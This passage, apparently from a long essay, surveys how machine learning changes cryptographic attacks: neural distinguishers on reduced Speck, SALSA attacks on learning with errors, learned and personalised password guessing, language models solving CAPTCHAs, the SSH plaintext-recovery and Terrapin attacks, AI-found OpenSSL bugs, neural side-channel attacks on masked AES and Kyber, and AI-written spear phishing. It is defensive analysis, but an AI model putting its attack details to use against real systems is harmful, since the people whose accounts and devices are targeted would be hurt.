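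Aron Gohr gave the best-known demonstration in 2019, with an attack on a reduced version of Speck, a cipher that the NSA designed for small devices. Speck's smallest version encrypts 32-bit blocks under a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. Gohr trained a neural network to distinguish pairs of ciphertexts whose plaintexts had a particular difference from random pairs. He generated the ten million training examples himself under random keys, so he needed no data from any victim.

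After seven rounds, the network was right 61.6% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.116 in the notation of a security game. A conventional method that used the full table of output-difference probabilities was right 59.1% of the time. This small improvement was useful because an attacker can combine the network's answers for many ciphertext pairs. Gohr used his networks in an attack that recovers the key of 11-round Speck in about 2^38 steps, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack.

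The training is precomputation, because the same network works against every key. It took only hours on one graphics card, which is very little compared with the work it saves. But the neural network was not essential. In 2021, Benamira and colleagues found that it was detecting patterns in the two or three rounds before the output, and they built a distinguisher without a neural network that was about as accurate and efficient. Conventional attacks also still reach more rounds. Neural attacks had reached 13 rounds by 2022, while Itai Dinur's conventional attack from 2014 reaches 14, although it is barely faster than trying every key.

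A second line of research attacks learning with errors, the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. In *SALSA* (2022), Wenger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, to predict the noisy answers to the problem's equations. A network that predicts them even moderately well contains information about the secret, which the attacker extracts by testing how the predictions change with selected inputs.

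SALSA only worked on secrets made of zeros and at most four ones. The secrets had up to 128 numbers, and recovering them took millions of equations. There are only about 11 million such secrets of length 128, so a computer could test them all. SALSA showed that a network could learn something about the secret, but not that training one was a good way to find it.

Its much stronger successor, *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Sotáková, Wenger and colleagues, 2023), recovered secrets of 350 numbers containing up to 60 ones. There are about 2^227 such secrets, far too many to test. The attack needed only 4 equations for each number in the secret, or 1,400 in total. It used conventional lattice techniques to combine these equations in many ways and produce enough training data. Combining them also made the errors larger, so the preprocessing had to balance the amount and quality of the data. *SALSA VERDE*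 (2023) extended the attack to secrets of 512 numbers that can include values other than 0 and 1. It did this partly by improving the lattice preprocessing, according to *NoMod* (2025).

Unlike Gohr's network, each SALSA model learns one particular secret. An attacker has to train a new model for each victim's key, so training belongs in R, not P, and cannot be shared across targets. Some of the lattice preprocessing could be reused if several victims had the same public equations, but ML-KEM prevents this by generating new equations for each key.

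*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger et al., 2025) compared the approach with conventional attacks. The tests used the dimensions of ML-KEM-512, but almost all of the secret's 512 numbers were zero. SALSA and an attack called Cool and Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero numbers in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack had recovered none after more than 1,100 hours. Cool and Cruel uses lattice preprocessing similar to SALSA's but no neural network, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the preprocessing than for the machine learning.

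A real ML-KEM-512 secret has about 350 non-zero numbers, so none of these attacks comes close to breaking the standard. Based on published evidence, learned attacks can compete with conventional ones on unusually easy secrets and shortened ciphers, but they don't clearly outperform them even there.

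## What if the secret or the test can be learned?

Trained models do much better against secrets that people choose than against randomly generated ones. A random 128-bit key has no pattern to learn, but people tend to pick similar passwords, and attackers can train on the millions that have leaked. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, have a related weakness because they depend on people being better than programs at some task. Cryptographers have written precise security definitions for both passwords and CAPTCHAs, but each definition includes an assumption about people. When that assumption is wrong, a trained model can exploit the error without any advance in mathematics.

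### One guess per attempt

Password-authenticated key exchange lets two computers that share only a password agree on a strong random key. In a secure protocol, an attacker who records the exchange can't use the recording to test passwords. The attacker has to interact with one of the computers, and can test only one password per interaction.

The standard definition assumes that every user draws a password uniformly at random from a dictionary D containing |D| passwords. A protocol is secure if every polynomial-time adversary that makes at most Q online attempts satisfies

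Adv(A) ≤ Q/|D| + ε(λ),

where ε is negligible. The first term is the chance of guessing the password in Q attempts, and the second covers attacks on the underlying cryptography. Raising λ shrinks only the second term, because the size of the dictionary is fixed. The definition therefore gives no useful guarantee until somebody supplies a number for Q.

By one common estimate, passwords that people choose provide about 20 bits of security against the best possible dictionary attack. If |D| is 2^20, or about a million, 100 guesses should succeed about 0.01% of the time.

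Real users don't choose uniformly, and many of them pick "123456". In 2016 the password researcher Ding Wang and a colleague proposed replacing Q/|D| with a curve fitted to leaked passwords:

Adv(A) ≈ C·Q^s + ε(λ).

The first term approximates the share of accounts that use one of the Q most popular passwords. For Dodonew, a Chinese gaming and shopping site that leaked 16 million passwords, C is 0.0194 and s is 0.212. The chance of success within 100 guesses is then 0.0194 × 100^0.212, or about 5.2%.

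| Guesses per account, Q | Uniform formula, \|D\| = 2^20 | Fitted curve | Measured in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00095% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.0095% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.095% | 8.4% | 8.6% |

The uniform formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than 3,000 at 10 guesses and about 90 at 1,000. It becomes an overestimate after roughly 290,000 guesses, when the attacker has run out of popular passwords, but few websites would allow that many attempts.

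Some protocol designers reply that they assume uniform passwords only for simplicity, and that their proofs also work for other distributions. This is a fair defence of the proofs, but it doesn't give users a reliable estimate of the attacker's success. Others bound the attacker's success after Q guesses by Q times the frequency of the most popular password. That bound is always valid, but for Dodonew it reaches 100% after 100 guesses, when the true success rate is 5.6%.

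The theorem about uniform passwords is still true, and the cryptography behind it may be sound, but real users don't choose their passwords uniformly at random. An attacker can exploit this with a list of popular passwords and doesn't need AI.

### How much do learned guessers add?

A trained model can rank passwords it has never seen, so it can keep supplying guesses after a list of leaked passwords runs out. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict each character of a password from the others. They tested it on passwords of at least eight characters that had to include upper- and lower-case letters, digits and symbols. The network guessed 70% of them within 10^15 guesses, compared with 57% for the next best method. It clearly outperformed other methods only after around 10^10 guesses.

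Melicher and colleagues estimated these results by sampling, because generating all the guesses would have taken too long. Their unoptimised program needed about 16 days on one graphics card to list 10^10 passwords. At that speed, 10^15 would take about 4,400 years. Comparing methods by the number of guesses therefore leaves out the computation needed to generate each guess, which can be much greater for a neural network than for a simple set of rules.

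A recent language-model guesser shows a similar pattern. In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on passwords from the RockYou leak of 2009. The training took 30 hours on a consumer graphics card. At 100,000 guesses the model did slightly worse than Hashcat, a standard program that applies hand-written rules to lists of words. At 10 million guesses it found 5.66% of the test passwords, against Hashcat's 4.65%, and at 100 million it found 22.53%. The test set included each password only once and excluded any that appeared in the training data, so these percentages understate the danger to a typical account, whose password may well be a popular one.

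The largest gains come from knowing something about the user. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) adapted language models to guess passwords from personal information. Their system guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 attempts, depending on the dataset, a relative improvement of 15% to 46% over the best earlier method. The earlier method, given the same kind of information, therefore already guessed at least two-thirds as many passwords.

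An old password is even more useful. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Li and Wang (2026) used a model to guess each user's password on one site from the same person's leaked password on another. Within 100 guesses, it succeeded for 25.4% of ordinary users and 10.3% of security-conscious ones. These figures exclude people who reused exactly the same password. Earlier surveys put that group at 20% to 59% of users, and an attacker with the leaked password can get into their accounts in one guess without AI.

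These results also show a limit of the fitted curve, which assumes that the attacker tries the same list against everyone. An attacker who knows a person's name or old password can revise the probability of each guess, much as Shannon's eavesdropper revises P(M) to P(M | E) after intercepting a message. The curve is therefore not an upper bound on a well-informed attacker's success.

Collecting personal details about each victim takes work. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models could do this automatically, which would make personalised guessing practical against many more people. Training on real passwords still seems to matter. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (2025), small general-purpose language models guessed poorly when simply given details such as a person's birth date and hobbies.

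### Measuring and limiting the guesses

Defenders can use the same models to measure a password's strength with far less computation than an attacker needs to guess it. An attacker must try all the likelier passwords before reaching the right one. A defender who already has the password can use the model to calculate that password's probability, then look up roughly how many passwords are more likely. Melicher and colleagues compressed their network to under a megabyte to run in a web browser, where it updated its estimate in about 17 milliseconds after each typed character. On one set of 3,062 passwords, it seriously overrated the strength of 164, compared with 270 for zxcvbn, one of the best existing meters.

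Such an estimate is only as good as the attack it simulates. Melicher and colleagues found that several guessing methods together cracked more passwords than their network did alone, so a meter based on one model will overrate some passwords. Later meters try to cover more kinds of attack. *EditPSM* accounts for the habit of reusing and slightly changing old passwords, and *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* (2026) covers Indian-language passwords, which earlier work had largely neglected.

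A website can also change the distribution of passwords by limiting how many people may share one. If no password belongs to more than 1 in 16,384 users, an attacker making 100 guesses from a common list succeeds at most 0.6% of the time. Ding Wang and his colleague predicted that this rule would inconvenience fewer than 17% of users on most sites. A stricter limit of one in a million would reduce the attacker's chance to 0.01%, but would force an average of about 39% of users to choose another password. Neither limit stops an attacker from guessing a password that is rare overall but obvious for a particular person.

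Rate limits act directly on Q. *Pass2Edit*, a 2023 paper on guessing modified passwords, cites a finding that 65% of top websites restrict login attempts through lockouts or similar measures. An attacker limited to 10 guesses gains nothing from a model whose advantage appears only after a million guesses. But a limit on each account does not limit the total number of guesses across accounts. On a site like Dodonew, 10 guesses at each of a million accounts would open about 33,000 of them.

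Rate limits also stop mattering if someone steals the website's password database. Websites normally store hashes of passwords, and an attacker who has the hashes can test guesses on their own computers. Q then depends on how much computing the attacker can do, which is why researchers study attacks with 10^15 guesses. An attacker who has a copy of a file encrypted under a password can test guesses in the same way.

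A second factor, such as a random key stored on a phone or smart card, changes the result more than a rate limit does. Without the device, the attacker can't log in even with the correct password, so better guessing provides no uplift. If the attacker has stolen the device, only the password protects the account, and the standard definition for two-factor schemes uses Q/|D| again, with the same unrealistic assumption about users. Strength meters, popularity limits and rate limits don't help if someone tricks the user into handing over the password, but a second factor still keeps out an attacker who has only the password.

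### A test built on an unsolved problem

More than 10 million websites use CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave these tests a cryptographic definition based on an unsolved problem in AI instead of a hard problem in mathematics.

The test's hardness is defined by what existing programs can do. The definition could not require every program to fail because, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program, and it passes the test.

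An AI problem, in their definition, consists of a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions, and a function f that gives the correct answers. Some people must be able to answer the questions. The problem is (δ, τ)-solved if there is a program A that takes at most τ steps on any question and satisfies

Pr[A(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ

for a question x drawn from the distribution. For example, a program that reads 80% of distorted words correctly in at most a billion steps makes that problem (0.8, 10^9)-solved. A problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program solves it to that standard and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find.

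A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- Any program that passes it with probability greater than η can be turned into a (δ, τ) solution to some (δ, τ)-hard AI problem.

The test's code must be public, and only its random choices stay hidden. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, and it rules out tests that depend on a secret set of questions.

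The second condition calls for a reduction. This is immediate for a test that shows a distorted picture and asks what it contains, because passing the test is the same as solving the problem. Von Ahn and colleagues also designed a test that shows two pictures and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. Suppose a program B passes this test with probability η. The reduction uses B to identify a distorted picture from a collection of N originals:

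1. It pairs the distorted picture with each of the N originals and runs B on every pair.
2. It keeps each original that B calls a match.
3. It picks one of these at random, or any original if there are none.

This finds the right original with probability at least

η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)),

and takes about N times as long as B. With 1,000 originals and a B that passes 99.9% of the time, the calculation allows for about two false matches alongside the true one, so the reduction succeeds at least a third of the time. If B passes only 90% of the time, the guarantee falls to 0.45%, which is not much better than picking one of 1,000 pictures blindly. A program could therefore be good enough to flood a website with fake accounts without the theorem implying much progress in AI. The reduction for full-domain hash signatures loses security in a similar way.

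Von Ahn and colleagues argued that the test would be useful whether or not anyone broke it. Until it is broken, websites can use it to tell people from programs. Anyone who breaks it, even an attacker with no interest in AI research, has solved an AI problem that has other uses, such as recognising distorted images. By around the time the paper appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time.

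This argument has held up only partly. Many recent CAPTCHA solvers are general-purpose models that companies built for other reasons, so the break was a by-product of an earlier advance in AI. A program can also exploit a weakness in one particular test, and many tests in use have no reduction that would turn such a program into a more general advance.

### What does it cost to pass?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models from 2025 on 18 types of CAPTCHA. GPT-5 did best, solving about 60% on the first try. At that rate, an attacker allowed three independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. The models' average success rate was above 40% on 11 of the 18 types but below 20% on six others.

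Later studies found similar rates for general-purpose models and a much higher rate for a specially trained model. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports 56.8% for GPT-5.4 and 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash on its own set of tests. An open model solved 39.3% before special training and 84.2% afterwards. *CaptchaAgent* (2026), using a model from 2025, reached 46.8% on the Open CaptchaWorld benchmark. People solve 93.3% of that benchmark, according to *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates for general-purpose models are probably out of date.

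Attackers have also long been able to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of commercial services whose workers solve 80% to 90% of CAPTCHAs for 0.5 to 2 US cents each. Allowing for failures, that is 0.6 to 2.5 cents per success. They estimated that GPT-5 costs less than 10 cents per success on the easier types and 10 to 100 times as much on the six hardest.

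AI had not clearly made CAPTCHAs cheaper to pass in 2025, based on these figures. Only a program can break a CAPTCHA under the definition, so paying a person to pass one does not count, although the website receives the same unwanted account. A program that passes at 9 cents counts even if it saves the attacker nothing. Some commercial services had started combining models with human workers, which suggests that AI was already worth using for some tests. Changes in model prices since then may have altered the cost comparison.

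### A wrong distribution and an expiry date

The password formula was wrong from the start because people never chose passwords uniformly. Learned guessers made the error more serious, mainly by using personal information, but a better model of users or a randomly generated secret can correct it. The definition of a CAPTCHA had no such error because it was explicitly based on what programs could do at the time. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually.

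They thought this was tolerable because a CAPTCHA only has to work for a short time. A program written next year can't pass a test given today, whereas an attack on encryption can expose messages recorded years ago. Websites could therefore replace each test when programs learned to pass it. Wang and colleagues showed that this can still work for a while. When they redesigned a test that leading models solved more than 95% of the time, the models' success rate fell to zero.

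However, a CAPTCHA has no security parameter to raise. Von Ahn and colleagues suggested asking for several correct answers in a row, which can separate people from programs only while people are better at the puzzles. If people solve 93% of puzzles and a program solves 60%, requiring five correct answers lets through about 8% of the program's attempts but turns away about 30% of people. Asking more questions and allowing an occasional mistake can lower both numbers, but takes more of everyone's time.

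Newer proposals mostly avoid assuming that people are better than machines at anything. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each person one credential, using iris scans, supervised ceremonies or other people's testimony. Attested hardware requires a separate approved device for each identity, so it relies on devices costing money and on their manufacturers being trustworthy. Privacy Pass lets a trusted issuer hand out a limited number of tokens, which a website can accept without learning who received them. The paper's own proposal assumes only that each channel can answer a limited number of challenges in a given time, whoever or whatever responds.

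A model that gets better at puzzles does not weaken any of these assumptions. But a personhood credential shows only that a person once obtained it, so someone who sells their credential to a bot operator defeats the system as cheaply as a paid CAPTCHA solver does.

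## Which attacks fall outside the security game?

Someone who sells a personhood credential to a bot operator breaks no cryptography. The sale is simply not among the moves that the system's definition allows. Every security game has gaps of this kind, because it lists the queries an adversary may make and the theorem covers only strategies built from those queries. If the game provides the oracles O₁, …, O_k, the theorem has the form

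Adv(A using O₁, …, O_k) ≤ ε(λ) for every polynomial-time A.

A security guarantee against "every polynomial-time A" covers all polynomial-time attacks that use only the interfaces listed in the game. An attacker with one more source of information may win every time without contradicting the guarantee. For example, no encryption scheme is secure against an attacker who can query an oracle that returns the secret key.

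In the chosen-plaintext game, the adversary sees only ciphertexts. An attacker facing a real server may also see its error messages, time its responses, measure its power use or send phishing emails to its staff. In a lecture titled *Attacking Real-World Security Protocols using Legacy Crypto*, Bhargavan distinguishes two gaps, one between a paper proof and the real protocol and another between the protocol and the deployed software. Attackers can exploit both, as the history of SSH shows.

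### A proof for SSH and an attack on it

Administrators usually log in to remote computers with SSH (Secure Shell), which divides traffic into packets. Each packet starts with a 32-bit number giving its length, followed by the data and random padding. The sender encrypts all of this and attaches an authentication tag, which lets the receiver detect tampering.

Encrypting the length makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where packets begin. But the receiver has to decrypt the length to know how much data to wait for, and can check the tag only once all the data has arrived. Until then, it is relying on a length that an attacker may have changed.

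*Authenticated encryption in SSH* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) found that SSH's existing encryption was insecure by the standards of a security game. It proposed several small changes and proved the modified versions secure, even against an adversary that can submit ciphertexts for decryption. In the paper's game, the decryption oracle takes a complete ciphertext and returns the same error symbol for every invalid one. After the first error it returns only that symbol, since a real SSH connection would have closed.

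Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009), in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, exploited behavior that this oracle leaves out. Real SSH servers accept data in pieces and use the decrypted length field, which is not in the model, to determine how much to wait for. An attacker can record an encrypted block from someone's session and send it back as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block, treats its first 32 bits as a length, and waits for that much data. It then checks the tag, finds it wrong and closes the connection, so the amount of data it accepted reveals the 32 bits.

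Those bits are not yet the original message, because SSH used cipher block chaining, which combines each block with the ciphertext block before it. But the attacker has seen both of the ciphertext blocks involved, so recovering the message takes only two ⊕ operations:

original text = decrypted block ⊕ old preceding block ⊕ new preceding block.

The attack would always succeed against a server that made no further checks, after the attacker had sent an average of 2^27 blocks, or about 2 gigabytes. But OpenSSH, which with its derivatives accounted for more than 80% of SSH software in use, also rejected lengths above 2^18 to prevent attackers from tying up the server. A random 32-bit number passes that test with probability 2^−14. The length also had to pass an alignment test, which a random number passes with probability 2^−4, so the attack recovered 32 bits with probability 2^−18, or about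 1 in 262,000. A simpler version of the attack recovered 14 bits with probability 2^−14, because any length that passes the first test must begin with 14 zeros.

These are small probabilities, and each failure closes the connection. But blindly guessing 32 bits succeeds with probability 2^−32, about 16,000 times lower, and a guesser wouldn't know when the guess was right. If a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time, the attacker can keep trying. Albrecht and colleagues calculated that timing each attempt carefully would reduce the number of connections to at most 2^14 + 2^4, or 16,400. In experiments on a virtual network, they recovered 14 bits several times, but they recovered 32 bits only after modifying the server to make success more likely.

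One of the versions with a security proof fared much worse. If programmers had added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way, an attacker could have distinguished the encryptions of two chosen messages every time. The proof had shown that an adversary's advantage was negligible. The theorem was still true, because the adversary it covered could not send half a packet and watch the server wait for the rest.

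OpenSSH's first fix made the two length errors look the same, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. The developers complained in their security advisory that the initial report contained no detailed technical description and that the UK agency handling it would not share what they needed. OpenSSH 5.2 then added more countermeasures.

A year later, Paterson and Watson (2010) repaired the definition in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*. In their game, the decryption oracle keeps a buffer, as a real server does, so the adversary can deliver ciphertext in fragments and observe what happens. They proved that a version of SSH using counter mode, a different way of encrypting long messages, is secure in this game under reasonable assumptions about its components. They described the 2009 attacks as partially invalidating the earlier analysis, though the failure was in applying that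 analysis to real servers.

This repair also left SSH open to attack. In 2023, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk published the Terrapin attack, which deletes packets from the start of an SSH connection without either side noticing. It works because the two computers exchange unauthenticated messages before encryption begins, and SSH does not reset its packet counter afterwards. A proof about the encrypted packets alone would not reveal the problem.

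SSH is not an isolated case. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke a widely used form of RSA encryption by observing how servers rejected malformed ciphertexts. In 2001 James Manger found a similar attack on implementations of its replacement, which did have a security proof. *Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011) concluded that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks outside the scope of existing formal analyses. The slides *Reconciling Provable Security and Practical Cryptography* state that proofs are about descriptions of algorithms, while attackers target executable code.

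Omitting an interface from the security game is more serious when the attacker has an AI agent. Albrecht and colleagues found their attack by reading OpenSSH's source code and comparing the ways it could fail. An agent can do the same kind of reading, run the software and try inputs that no game includes, with much less human labour. Both omitted interfaces and mathematical attacks are therefore likely to take less labour to find.

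### Bugs in cryptographic code

The challenger in a security game executes the algorithm exactly as designed. Real programs use a library such as OpenSSL, and a programming error in the library can act like an extra oracle. For example, The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) describes an error in OpenSSL's code for DTLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic such as internet calls. The error could send pieces of the program's memory, which can contain passwords and keys, over the network unencrypted. No query in the standard encryption games returns the program's memory.

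AI systems have become good at finding such errors. OpenSSL's January 2026 release fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all reported by AISLE, a start-up that builds an AI system to find them. OpenSSL rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The most serious was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. It affected the code for reading certain encrypted messages, and could crash a program or possibly let an attacker run their own code.

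Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found exploitable errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it began looking for flaws in the mathematics. The report does not give the number or severity of the errors. Most of the full-strength breaks in Fluri and colleagues' tests also came from bugs in the code.

Bugs continued to turn up after January. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that each library fixed about a dozen vulnerabilities in September 2026, some of them high severity. Counts like these don't measure uplift, because they don't show how many of the bugs people would have found without AI, how long that would have taken, or how many an attacker could use. Ten low-severity bugs may be worth less to an attacker than one serious one. Still, programmers and automated tests had examined OpenSSL for decades,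 so the January result is good evidence that AI can find errors that those methods miss.

The formal fix is to prove theorems about the code as well as the algorithm. HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code is used in Firefox and the Linux kernel, comes with machine-checked proofs that it computes the right function and doesn't misuse memory. The proofs also show that secret values never affect which instructions the program executes or which memory addresses it reads. That removes the most common causes of timing leaks, but the chip can still leak secrets in other ways.

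### What a chip gives away

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as a device's running time or power consumption. A chip uses slightly different amounts of power to process different data, so an attacker who measures the power during encryption can learn something about the key. Each measurement is noisy, but a statistical attack can combine many of them. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, implementations of provably secure schemes can fail in this way or because their random numbers are too predictable.

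Since the 2000s, cryptographers have written definitions of leakage resilience, which give the adversary some of this information. In one common version, the adversary can submit any efficient functions f and receive f(k), where k is the secret key, as long as the answers total at most ℓ bits. ℓ has to be smaller than the length of the key, or the adversary could ask for the whole key. Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan studied this kind of leakage for public-key encryption in 2009.

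The leakage must also stop before the adversary receives the challenge ciphertext. Otherwise the adversary could win the game by choosing a function that decrypts the challenge and leaks a single bit identifying which of its two messages was encrypted.

For games where the adversary must produce a key or a forged signature, a short argument shows how much ℓ bits of leakage can help. An adversary without leakage can guess the ℓ bits at random, and is right with probability 1/2^ℓ. It can then run the attack that needs them. Therefore

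Pr[success with leakage] ≤ 2^ℓ × Pr[success without leakage].

In the earlier AES-128 example, the attacker's chance of success was 2^−48. A leak of 20 bits raises the bound to 2^−28, about 1 in 270 million, and a leak of 48 bits raises it to 1, so it no longer limits the attacker. Some public-key schemes tolerate much more leakage than this argument suggests. In 2009, Naor and Segev built schemes that remain secure even if nearly all the bits of a long key leak.

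A device leaks a little every time it runs, so it eventually exceeds any fixed limit on total leakage. Dziembowski and Pietrzak dealt with this in 2008 by limiting the leakage per operation and having the device update its secret after each one. Their proof assumes that only the parts of memory in use at the time leak. A larger problem is that the length of the leaked data is a poor measure of what the attacker learns. A recording of a chip's power consumption can contain thousands of numbers, far more data than the key itself, but most of it is noise.

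Other definitions therefore measure the information in each recording instead of its length. They support proofs about masking, the main countermeasure. The device splits each secret value x into d random shares,

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x_d,

and computes on the shares separately. Any d − 1 of them reveal nothing about x, for the same reason that Shannon's coin toss hides "yes" and "no". If each recording gives the attacker I bits of information about each share, the number of recordings needed grows roughly as

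1 / I^d,

ignoring constants. With I = 0.01, that is 100 recordings for an unprotected value, 10,000 for two shares and a million for three. With I = 0.5, six shares require only 64 recordings. Masking works well only if each share is already hard to read.

Neural networks have made it easier to extract the information a chip leaks. The standard comparison uses ASCAD, a public set of recordings from a chip running a masked version of AES. The attacker trains a network on 50,000 recordings with known keys, then uses it on recordings with an unknown key. The network in *Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks* (Zaid et al., 2020) needed 191 recordings to recover a byte of the key, compared with about 450 for a conventional statistical attack and 1,146 for an earlier neural network. Many devices add random delays so that recordings don't line up. With simulated delays,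 the new network still needed fewer than 300 recordings, while the earlier one needed about 5,000 or more.

Perin, Wu and Picek (2022), in *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, reduced the number of recordings needed to break ASCAD to one. Part of that improvement came from better learning, and part came from giving the network much more of each recording than the short section earlier studies had used.

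In 2022, Dubrova, Ngo, Gärtner and Wang also used neural networks to attack a masked implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber, the scheme that NIST standardised as ML-KEM, on a common type of small processor. They trained a network on a version with fewer shares, copied some of its weights into a network for one more share, and repeated this. Even with six shares, they recovered each bit of the secret message with more than 99% probability. This doesn't contradict the theorems about masking, which assume enough noise in every share, and it isn't evidence about how hard the lattice problem is.

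An attacker can reuse a trained neural network against other devices of the same model, although small differences between chips make the network less accurate. The attacker still needs measuring equipment near the target. A better network needs fewer measurements, which helps a lot against a stolen smart card but very little against a server in a guarded building.

### People as an interface

Phishing falls outside most security games because they model the honest user as an algorithm that never gives its key to a stranger, while real users sometimes do. Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people reveal passwords or run harmful software. Language models can write these messages and research the recipients.

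In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. Among recipients of generic phishing emails, 12% clicked a link. The rate was 54% for personalised emails written by human experts and for emails that AI models researched and wrote automatically. It was 56% when a person checked and improved the AI's work.

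AI made the emails far cheaper to produce, though no more persuasive than an expert's. An expert spent about 34 minutes on each email, while a person working with the AI spent less than three. Given the success rates, each click took about an hour of labour for the expert and five minutes for the person with AI. At $30 an hour, a click costs about $31 with the expert and $2.40 with AI. These figures omit the cost of the models and of setting up the campaign. The success rates may also be too high for real attacks, because the participants had agreed to receive marketing emails for a study and because clicking a link is not the same as handing over a password. The models date from 2024, so today's may be more persuasive or need less supervision.

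Attackers can often buy a password instead of tricking someone into revealing it. Criminals infect computers with programs that copy saved passwords, then sell the passwords, often for around $10 per computer. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers first got in with stolen or guessed credentials in 22% of the breaches it analysed, by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 20%, and by phishing in 16%.

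Some security games do include stolen secrets. Definitions of key exchange usually give the adversary a corruption query, which returns a user's long-term key, and require the protocol to protect whatever it still can. One common requirement is forward secrecy, which means that stealing a long-term key today must not reveal messages from past sessions. The query always succeeds and takes the adversary no effort. It therefore helps a designer limit the damage from a theft, but it leaves out how likely the theft is and how much effort it takes, which someone comparing attackers with and without AI needs to know.

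Designers can also remove the secret that a person could reveal. With a passkey or hardware security key, the user's device signs each login together with the website's address. A fake website receives a signature for the wrong address, which the real site will reject. Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues gave a security proof for the underlying FIDO2 standard in 2021. Google reported in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. But malware on the user's computer can wait until the user has logged in and then copy the browser cookie that keeps the session open. The security proof for the login covers neither the cookie nor an infected computer.

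### When the cryptography is perfect

Another approach to formal security concentrates on how messages fit together and ignores how encryption works. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced a model in which the attacker controls the whole network. The attacker can read, block, replay, alter and invent messages, and can take part in the protocol as an ordinary user. But the model assumes perfect cryptography, so nobody can learn anything about a message from its ciphertext without the key.

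This model is useful for finding flaws in the logic of a protocol. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a protocol for two users to confirm each other's identity over a network. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant could relay messages so that one user mistook the attacker for another user. The attack doesn't break any encryption, and adding a name to one message prevents it.

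| | Dolev–Yao model | Computational model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Symbols, such as "m encrypted under k" | Strings of bits |
| Attacker's abilities | A fixed list of rules for combining and opening messages | Any polynomial-time algorithm using the game's oracles |
| Result of an analysis | An attack exists or it doesn't | A bound on the attacker's advantage |
| Cost of an attack | Not counted | Steps and queries |
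| Example tools | Tamarin, ProVerif | EasyCrypt, CryptoVerif |

Because the Dolev–Yao model has only a few rules, programs can search it automatically for attacks. These searches don't always finish, since no algorithm can decide whether every protocol keeps its secrets when users may run it any number of times. Computational proofs usually need more human guidance but make weaker assumptions about the encryption. In 2000 Abadi and Rogaway proved that, under certain conditions, a result in the Dolev–Yao model implies a corresponding result in the computational model.

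Either model can omit the behaviour that an attacker exploits. A typical Dolev–Yao description of SSH would treat an encrypted packet as a single symbol. The attacker in that model could not send part of a packet, so the analysis would miss the 2009 attack, as the computational analysis did.

Translating a protocol into a form that these tools accept takes considerable expertise. In *CrypFormBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do it. They collected 4,549 files from existing projects and removed duplicates and badly formatted files, which left 3,590. When they ran these through the appropriate tools, 972 produced errors and 781 ran out of time, so almost half gave no usable answer. They selected 700 files from the rest, in seven formal languages, covering 677 schemes and 160 security properties.

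The models had to explain existing files, fill in missing parts, write new files from a description, translate files between languages and correct mistakes. A generated file had to run in the verification tool and meet the intended security goals. Most of the nine models did well at explaining and completing files but struggled with the other tasks. The best, Claude 3.5, scored 48.7 out of 100. Li and colleagues concluded that models could provide a first draft, but people still needed verification tools to check and refine it.

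Those scores are out of date, because Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, two of the models tested, are from 2024. By late 2026 language models were writing very long formal proofs about software. However, the benchmark also revealed a problem that better proof-writing doesn't fix. A file can run without errors and still describe the wrong protocol, for example by leaving out a security claim or confusing the roles of two users. The tool then gives a correct answer about the file, which may not be true of the intended protocol.

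### Can we widen the game and verify the code?

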